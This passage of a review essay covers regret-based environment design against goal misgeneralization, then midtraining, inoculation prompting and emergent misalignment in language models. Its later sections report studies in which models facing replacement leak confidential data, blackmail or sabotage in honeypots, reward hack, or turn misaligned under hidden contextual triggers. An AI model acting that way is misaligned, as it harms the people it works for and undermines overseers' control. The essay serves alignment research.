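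By the second theorem, any policy within t of the optimum for this objective is also within t of the best possible average on every distribution of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within t of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most t in each level, and its average regret is at most t for any mix of levels. In the example, the policy that pursues the proxy has a regret above 0.5 in the separating levels, so it can't be within 0.02 of the optimum. The share e doesn't appear in the theorem because the adversary can play a rare level as often as it likes. Conversely, any policy within t of the best average on every distribution is also within t of the optimum for this objective.

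The comparison somewhat overstates the adversary's advantage, because the two theorems use the same t for targets of very different difficulty. Getting within 0.02 of the best average is much easier than getting within 0.02 of the best in every level, and the theorem doesn't show that training can achieve the latter. The adversary's real advantage is that it increases the proxy policy's shortfall. With random sampling, the proxy policy in the example falls short of the best average by slightly more than e × C, or 0.005, so training would have to come within 0.005 of the best average to exclude it. If e were one in 100,000, training would have to come within 0.000005. Against an ideal adversary, the same policy falls short by more than 0.5, whatever e is.

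The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If its levels produce s less regret than the worst possible choice, the bound rises from t to t + s. The guarantee can weaken much more when the agent can't see everything about its situation. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, with time to open only one. The agent can do no better than pick at random, so the adversary can always cause a regret of 0.5. An agent that loses 0.4 by pursuing a proxy goal in other, fully visible mazes then has no incentive to improve there, because those mazes aren't the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that would keep reducing regret in other levels once the worst case can't improve.

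### Searching for rare levels

Training against an adversary that chooses levels is called unsupervised environment design. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats random sampling as the special case in which the program choosing the levels ranks none of them above another.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two adversaries. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels, tests the agent on them, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. The agent learns only from levels in the store. The other adversary, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high enough. In the main experiments, these changes could turn one separating level into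 many similar ones, but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

The researchers tested these methods in three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, the mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels and ten keys and three chests in separating levels. The share of separating levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with comparison runs at 0% and 100%.

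The 10% threshold given earlier for random sampling applies to the corner and key environments, and the 1% threshold applies to the dish environment. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the game played one level per update, the researchers' settings imply that each run in the corner environment used about 1.5 million levels. With separating mazes making up 1% of those levels, agents would have trained on roughly 15,000 of them and still learned to run to the corner.

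Regret-based selection did better in most cases. In the corner environment, every version of it prevented the problem at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most successful combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, prevented the problem in all three environments at every share above zero. At the lowest share, random draws would have produced only about 16 separating mazes in a whole run of the corner task, so ACCEL's edits, which multiplied them, probably mattered a great deal. Still, when tested on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, some agents reached the cheese in most positions but consistently missed it in a few.

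Training longer with random sampling was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish environment, random sampling gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of random sampling did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per step, because the adversary also has to test levels, but this is much less than the 7.5-fold difference in steps.

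The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to these environments. In the dish experiment, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input represented each once, even random sampling worked fairly well at low shares. Repeating the dish made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The share that random sampling needs therefore depends on how noticeable the proxy is, which designers of a more complicated system may have no way to measure.

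### When no training level separates the goals

An adversary that only selects among sampled levels can't select a separating level if none are sampled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let ACCEL edit levels in other ways, by moving the cheese to a random square or changing the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with separating levels, even though the original training distribution contained none, and the agents learned the intended goal.

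The adversary's search was fairly easy. A random square is almost never the corner, so nearly every edited maze with reachable cheese separates the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Random sampling from these edited mazes would probably have worked too. The result does show that the adversary can go beyond the original distribution if someone has made the relevant feature adjustable. Here, the designers have to let the position of the cheese vary, even if they don't suspect that the mouse will learn to run to the corner.

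Such variety is easy to arrange in a simulated maze. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety in the real world, where many features stay fixed throughout training. Sometimes the fix is clear after the failure. When an agent followed a bot to coloured spheres in the wrong order, the developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn which ones to follow.

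A system that keeps learning while in use may eventually create the situations that its earlier training lacked. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it was too clumsy to cut many, so getting better at cutting served both "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it cut them all down and could not recover. Continued learning can therefore correct a mistaken goal, but only if the system and its surroundings survive the mistake.

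### When the estimate of regret is wrong

To calculate regret exactly, the adversary requires the best possible result for each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute this in their mazes. For keys and chests, their program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. Nobody can do this in more complicated environments, because it would require already having the optimal policy.

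The practical estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has earned in a level minus its current average there. In the key environment, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level has ten keys and three chests, and that the agent always goes after keys and opens only one chest. Its true regret, counted in chests, is 2, but its best result and its average are both 1, so the estimate is zero. In an ordinary level where it opens two chests on average and once opened three, the estimate is 1. The adversary will therefore keep the ordinary level and drop the one that exposes the proxy. In the experiment, the adversary played separating levels no more often than they occurred in the training distribution, and its greater freedom to edit levels seems to have worsened the result.

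This weakness matters because it is greatest for the most consistent agents. The estimate finds levels where the agent sometimes does well and sometimes doesn't, but an agent that has fully adopted a proxy may fail in the same way every time. In simple mazes it might still reach the cheese by accident, which is enough to show that a better result is possible. Accidental success is less likely in a task that takes many correct steps in a row.

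Other estimates have related problems. PAIRED, with which Dennis and colleagues introduced regret-based environment design in 2020, trains two agents. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as estimating regret by the difference between their results. If both agents learned the same proxy, that difference would be zero in the levels that expose the proxy. *Dreaming in Code* describes a newer alternative called learnability, which favours levels that the agent can sometimes solve but hasn't mastered. That may teach skills well, but if an agent never goes to the cheese, separating mazes would look unlearnable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

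Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates that, under certain conditions on the reward, an agent that reaches an equilibrium with the adversary must be able to solve every solvable level. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its strategy. The experiments on keys and chests show that training can end far from this equilibrium when the adversary's estimate is poor.

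### The adversary compared with a teacher

A teacher who uses set cover lists the wrong hypotheses and picks examples to rule them out. The adversary doesn't need a list because it responds to what the agent currently does. If the mouse earns nothing in a maze where it could have earned 1, the adversary can select that maze without any description of the corner proxy. If training then replaces that proxy with another, the new one will cause regret in different mazes, and the adversary can select those. The main advantage of random sampling is that it works against mistakes nobody foresaw. The adversary shares this advantage, and it doesn't have to wait for rare levels to turn up often enough.

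Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that adversarial selection of training situations should also improve as AI does, because more capable systems will find or build rare situations that weaker ones would miss. This could matter because broader training also makes an agent more competent, and a more competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

However, this method depends on the reward being correct in the rare situations the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since designers often write a reward with ordinary cases in mind. A faulty reward could make the adversary harmful. Suppose cheese gives a reward of 1, but a bug gives a reward of 5 for standing in a certain kind of gap between walls, which occurs in one maze in 100,000. A mouse that goes to the cheese as intended has a regret of 4 in that maze, more than it could have in any maze without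 the bug. The adversary would therefore keep choosing mazes with the gap, which random sampling would hardly ever produce, until the mouse learned to exploit the bug.

A human teacher might notice that something was wrong with the lesson, but a program that only calculates regret would not. One possible safeguard is to include uncertainty about the reward in the objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers rewards that are only correlated with what the designers want. It suggests minimising the worst regret over all plausible strengths of that correlation, in case the designers have misjudged it, but leaves this for future work.

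The same problem affects agents based on language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists several ways to build training environments for them, including generated code, learned models of the world and live applications. These make it easier to reach unusual situations. But one system it covers, ZeroGUI, uses a model both to invent on-screen tasks and to estimate from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. These estimates may be least reliable in the unusual cases an adversary would look for. When the reward comes from an evaluator, satisfying the evaluator is also a proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn this proxy even if every evaluation during training is correct.

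### Variety in language models and goals from earlier training

Evidence from language models also suggests that training situations have to vary in the right ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a misaligned model on human feedback in the usual way. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but not in agentic tasks. More variety within chat would not necessarily have closed that gap.

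*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct test on guard models, which are trained to flag bad behaviour in conversations. The researchers added examples of other kinds of failure to the training data, then measured how well the guards detected kinds they hadn't been trained on. Detection of scheming improved consistently, but for some other failures the extra variety had little effect or made detection worse. This is evidence against the idea that adding varied data will be enough without a method for finding the cases that matter. It isn't evidence against regret-based training, because guard models classify conversations and don't pursue goals in an environment.

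Systems also usually go through several stages of training, and a goal learned in one stage can survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, sometimes training an agent on one goal and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

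Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the diagonal line. Both groups used similar networks and the same training algorithm, so it seems hard to predict from general principles which feature will become the proxy. This favours methods that work without predicting the proxy.

Brown and Young also found that agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed target. If all features start at zero, agents learn them equally fast, and the target is 2, then training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 1 from its shape, so training adds only 0.5 each to "cross"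 and "black". "Red" stays at 1, so the agent will prefer a red ring to a black one, although it trained most recently on a black object.

No red objects appeared in the second stage, so nothing there contradicted the value of "red". In the model, adding red objects that earn no reward would lower that value. Situations that separate the new goal from its obvious rivals may therefore not be enough if they don't also separate it from what the system learned earlier. It is less certain how much the order of training matters, because a version of the model that ignored order predicted preferences almost as well, and the experiments covered one type of network and trained each agent from a single random seed.

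## The case for giving reasons as well as examples

The agents that Brown and Young trained kept valuing features of their first goal when nothing in later training contradicted those features. Developers of language models can use the same effect. If their examples of good behaviour fit several goals, what the model learned earlier may determine which goal it adopts.

The argument for giving reasons is that demonstrations show what to do but rarely show why. Suppose an assistant declines to help someone forge an invoice. It might be following a rule against forgery, protecting the person who would pay the invoice, or avoiding anything that looks like a crime. Any of these motives would explain the refusal, but they would lead to different responses to a lawful scheme that would ruin the same person. A developer could add examples to rule out unintended principles one at a time, but when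 the intended principle is complicated, there are a great many others to rule out. The developer could instead state the principle and the reasons for it.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Next, in midtraining, it still learns by predicting text, but from a much smaller set of documents that the developers have selected or produced. Finally, in fine-tuning, it learns from examples of behaviour, usually conversations in which an assistant responds as the developers want. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reproduce those responses, while reinforcement learning rewards good responses that the model generates itself.

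Li and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining in May 2026. This method trains a model on documents, written by language models, that discuss the developer's model spec, a statement of how the model should behave and why. The model is then fine-tuned on demonstrations of the behaviour.

### One set of cheeses, two values

Li and colleagues tested the idea with preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they value American culture, or because they like those cheeses. They wrote two specs, one giving affordability as the reason and the other giving American culture. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences.

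The two models generalised differently, although no cheese in the data distinguished valuing affordability from being pro-American. The model given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the model given the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents alone might have had this effect, since a model trained on praise of affordability may favour cheap things. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on the documents but not the cheeses, and these expressed the intended value less than models trained on both.

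Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and looked more closely at this point. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, the documents change what the cheeses teach only if

[T(documents, cheeses) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheeses only) − T(neither)] > 0.

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese training on a model that has had the documents, and the second is its effect on one that hasn't. Two values and six models gave twelve such comparisons, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was positive for American values but not for affordability. The repetition was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code weren't public, and it used one training run per condition, where Li and colleagues had used four.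 The results still suggest that the documents often shift a model's values directly, and only sometimes change how it interprets the examples.

### Misaligned agents

Li and colleagues then studied a more serious problem, using a test called agentic misalignment. In this test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no such incentive to do harm, so the test was very different from the model's fine-tuning data.

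The spec for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It covered how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning that the ends justify the means can go wrong for a model with limited knowledge, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Midtraining on documents about this spec, followed by fine-tuning, reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14% respectively.

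The documents in that experiment contained both rules and reasons. To find out how much the reasons mattered, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the extra detail improved behaviour. The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Detailed rules can therefore provide some of the benefit of reasons, perhaps because they also rule out wrong readings of the original rules.

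### Reasons inside the examples

Developers can also put the reasons into the examples. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that misbehaved in 22% of cases in a set of honeypots. These staged situations gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant resisted in these transcripts too, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a set almost three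 times as large reduced it to about 1%.

A refusal without an explanation fits the narrow rule "turn down this kind of temptation" as well as it fits a broader principle. An explanation adds sentences that the narrow rule gives no reason to expect. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of the response, so those sentences are further evidence about whether the rule or the principle is right, even though the action is the same.

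The most efficient training data was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain by behaving badly. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the honeypots, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment of its alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on honeypots like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on data that resembles a test can therefore make the test less informative without fixing the underlying problem.

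It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the reasons themselves. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to its starting level. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the explanation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The transcripts from the first experiment are better evidence because the assistant resisted the temptation in both sets, though the added instruction probably also made it more cautious.

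Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories focused on blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

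A team at Google DeepMind applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved behaviour on all of its alignment tests, and midtraining helped on most of them. But the team spent weeks getting midtraining to work, and its early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team's examples also led the model to make almost the same mistake that Gopher made with 6 + 2. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team gave it conversations in which the user's request was vague and the model asked. Each example was sensible, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask", and the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

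### The charter and the cheapest crew

The most thorough challenge to midtraining came from Baines and colleagues in September 2026. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk could either follow a charter, which has no rule about cost, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it has enough skill, has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties.

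The researchers could make the two goals lead to the same choice or different choices by changing the crews' prices. In one example, only a crew called Kest has enough skill for the voyage, and it is also the cheapest at 405 coins. The next cheapest crew charges 510. Kest is therefore the right choice under either goal. If Kest charged 600 coins, the same voyage would be a separating example.

The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. After some general training in following instructions, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 voyages. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the two goals agreed on every voyage. In the others, 164 voyages (2%) were separating examples that favoured one goal. The table gives the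 share of decisions that followed the charter in new cases where the goals disagreed.

| Midtraining documents | No separating examples | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

The first column supports Li and colleagues. When the fine-tuning data fitted both goals, the documents almost completely determined which one the model followed. The charter documents led it to follow the charter 90% of the time, and the profit documents led it to choose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

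The other columns show how easily examples can override the documents. Replacing 164 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. In the reverse case, 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The model still chose profit more often than the charter in that second case (46% to 38%), although Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals.

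Increasing the documents about the charter from 190 million tokens to a billion raised charter-following after the profit examples only from 13% to 17%. In two smaller models, charter-following fell from 65% to 9% (Gemma 3 12B) and from 75% to 5% (Gemma 3 27B). The documents lost most of their influence, whichever goal they had taught, when 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the other 80% fitted both.

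These models were far more sensitive than the maze agents to examples that separated the goals. Some of the maze agents kept following a proxy until about 10% of their training levels separated the goals. The models' sensitivity is useful if the examples are correct. With unrelated documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77%, most of the way to the rate achieved with 190 million tokens of documents about the charter.

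Some of the documents' effect may have come from examples. About half of the documents worked through particular cases, and the language models that wrote them were free to include cases where the charter and profit disagreed. To test this, the researchers midtrained Gemma 3 12B on documents that described the charter without working through any cases. With fine-tuning data that fitted both goals, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37%, so most of the gain depended on seeing the charter applied.

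### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Supporters of midtraining hope it will cover situations that no one can demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning data that always followed the charter. Seven of the charter's rules can determine which crew gets a voyage. The documents covered all seven, but only five ever determined the choice in the fine-tuning examples.

Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including models that had never seen the charter documents. When one of the other two rules decided the case, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with training on the charter documents and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Removing worked examples of those two rules from the documents reduced the improvement.

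The results were worse in an experiment with "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The documents taught eight unusual rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four rules in about 75% of the problems designed to test them. This fell to 68% after fine-tuning on 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. The demonstrations didn't contradict these four rules, but never used them. Training a model to imitate code that lacks a feature may be enough to teach it not to use that feature.

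Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence further. The researchers added the effects of midtraining to a version of Gemma 4 that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, then rewarded it for correct assignments on voyages where the charter and profit agreed. When the model answered without reasoning, the charter documents made only an 8% difference compared with the control, and both versions usually chose profit. When the model could reason before answering, the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often considered the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

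The reward was the same for both goals, so it can't explain why the models chose profit. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, and choosing the cheapest crew may have been an easier rule to discover and apply than a charter with seven conditions. One would expect this result from Langosco and colleagues' account of simple proxies, although Baines and colleagues did not test that explanation.

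OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported an earlier negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, and a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

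On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, though the gaps were small. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents did as well as or better than the model trained on none. On one broad test, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the model trained on the other set. When the three models acted as agents, their average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training.

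This experiment is weaker evidence against model spec midtraining than it may seem. The documents showed AI systems choosing between good and bad actions and gave reasons for the choices, but they did not teach a particular model's spec. The later training also contained no demonstrations of aligned behaviour that the documents could help the model interpret. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, but they rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Together, the two results suggest that what a model learns from documents lasts longer when later training rewards the model for acting on it.

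### How context changes what an example teaches

The situation in which an example takes place can also provide a reason. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from that work in which the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues attributed this to the request, which accounts for the code without malicious intent. When users haven't asked for insecure code, the code is evidence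 that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful, because a helpful assistant wouldn't secretly endanger a user. When they have asked for it for a legitimate purpose, both hypotheses predict the same code, so the code no longer favors either one.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction to the examples that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn, and they remove it when the model goes into use. In one experiment, every response in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

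The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model most where it gave the training response a low probability. In an invented example, a model might give a Spanish response to an English question a probability of 1%, so training would change it a lot. If the instruction raises that probability to 99%, training changes the model very little, and it becomes hardly more likely to use Spanish in general. The capital letters still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them.

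The instruction has to describe the trait. Telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, but telling it only that it wrote code for users did not. An instruction can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" during later training was then about as effective against Spanish as asking for Spanish directly, though "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

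This method limits where a trait appears but doesn't necessarily remove it. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on insecure code that was requested for a class. When test questions resembled the training requests by mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Without those cues, the rate was close to zero. A model trained on secure code stayed close to zero with or without them. A second model, GPT-4o, showed only a very weak effect.

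Inoculation left similar triggers. In one experiment, models gradually learned from the training data to identify as Hitler when questions had a certain format. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying mostly suppressed this, but repeating the instruction later brought the behaviour back almost every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought it back. The models had apparently learned to associate the behaviour with the instruction's wording as well as its meaning.

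Adding good examples can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes ruled out "always cause harm", but every recipe fitted "cause harm when fish are involved". The data contained no harmless fish recipes, which would have counted against that rule.

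### Documents that explain the context

Midtraining could in principle give an instruction a clearer meaning before fine-tuning uses it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new word to a model's vocabulary as the name of a special research mode. They midtrained the model on documents describing AI systems that behaved badly in this mode, so that researchers could study them, and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with an instruction saying it was in this mode.

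Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions without the documents. Misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model also kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and needed no documents. When the instruction said that the assistant was in "quarantine mode" instead of using the invented word, risky advice rose back to 51%.

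The method was also hard to tune. It worked best with 300 million tokens of documents, and increasing this to 1.8 billion raised risky advice outside the mode to 38%. This may be because each document both describes bad behaviour and confines it to the mode, and with enough repetition the model learns the behaviour better than the restriction. Settings that worked for a model with 120 billion parameters did not work consistently for a smaller or a larger one.

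Believing a reason may also not be enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack, or exploit flaws in its reward. Training on documents taught a model that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief even in debate and under adversarial questioning, and judged its own hacking more favourably. Yet the documents did not prevent the broader misalignment, while instructions during training that presented hacking as acceptable did. Information given with an example seems to affect what a model learns from it more reliably than a belief taught earlier.

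*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes a different use for an invented word. Developers first train only the word's representation, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that the word comes to stand for the unwanted behaviour. They then use the word as the entire instruction during fine-tuning and delete it from the model's vocabulary before release. Deleting the word is meant to make the trigger hard to reach, but it can't by itself ensure that no ordinary phrase has a similar effect.

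### Weighing reasons against separating examples

In Bayesian terms, documents can change how plausible each hypothesis is before fine-tuning begins. Only examples that separate two hypotheses change their relative plausibility, so the documents' influence persists when the examples fit both equally well. This describes the first column of the charter results well, but the effect in the third column is larger than simply combining two opposing pieces of evidence would produce. If the charter documents had carried as much weight after the profit examples as they did without them, GLM-4.5-Air would have divided its choices about evenly between the charter and profit, but it chose profit 82% of the time. The separating examples seem to have greatly reduced the documents' influence as well as outweighing it.

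Documents offered more protection when the test was unlike the fine-tuning data. Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that violated the spec. Misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had the documents and reached 65% in the model without them. With 20% replaced, the model with the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as it had before any of this training. The separating examples in the charter experiment involved the same task as the test. In the email experiment they were conversations, while the test was a long task with tools. That could explain why the documents gave more protection in the email experiment, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

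Reasons can also reduce the number of demonstrations a developer needs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result with the documents, depending on the model and on whether the data included written-out reasoning. But when the researchers gave Qwen3-32B up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them. By then both versions almost never misbehaved, so the test could no longer show whether the documents helped.

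A developer who relies on reasons must therefore check that no small part of the fine-tuning data teaches something else. Asking the model about its values is a poor way to do this. Baines and colleagues questioned the two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one of which followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Their answers were similarly accurate about the charter's rules and similarly likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

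## Whether the learner must know that it is being taught

Knowing that someone chose its examples in order to teach is simpler for a learner than knowing why a response is right. Shafto and colleagues attribute much of the gain from teaching to this knowledge, but most work on machine teaching doesn't assume that the learner has it.

A separating example works on any learner that takes its data into account, no matter who chose the example. But in the earlier case of {a} and {a, b}, the example a fits both hypotheses, and it counts strongly against {a, b} only for a learner that trusts the teacher. The dispute is about how much evidence the teacher's choice adds, and whether a learner can rely on it.

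### Why standard training is literal

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a sum of losses:

L(θ) = ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + ℓ(x₂, y₂; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ).

Each term in the training loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and depends only on the input x, the label y and the parameters. Its value is the same whether a teacher picked the example or a random process produced it. The same examples in the same order therefore produce the same trained model, however they were chosen.

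A classifier is usually trained with the loss −log P(y|x, θ), where P(y|x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss leaves out the probability that the input x was chosen, which amounts to assuming weak sampling. Pretraining a language model is closer to strong sampling, because the model is trained to predict the whole text. On a list of even numbers up to 1,000, a model that spreads its probability equally over the even numbers has a loss lower by log 2 per number than one that spreads it equally over all whole numbers in that range. This corresponds to the doubling of the odds under strong sampling.

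Neither loss makes the learner pedagogical. A pedagogical learner needs the probability that a teacher would choose the whole set of examples, and that probability doesn't split into one independent term per example. How useful 202 is depends on whether the teacher has already shown 18, and on what else the teacher could have shown.

### Rules about strings, taught by people

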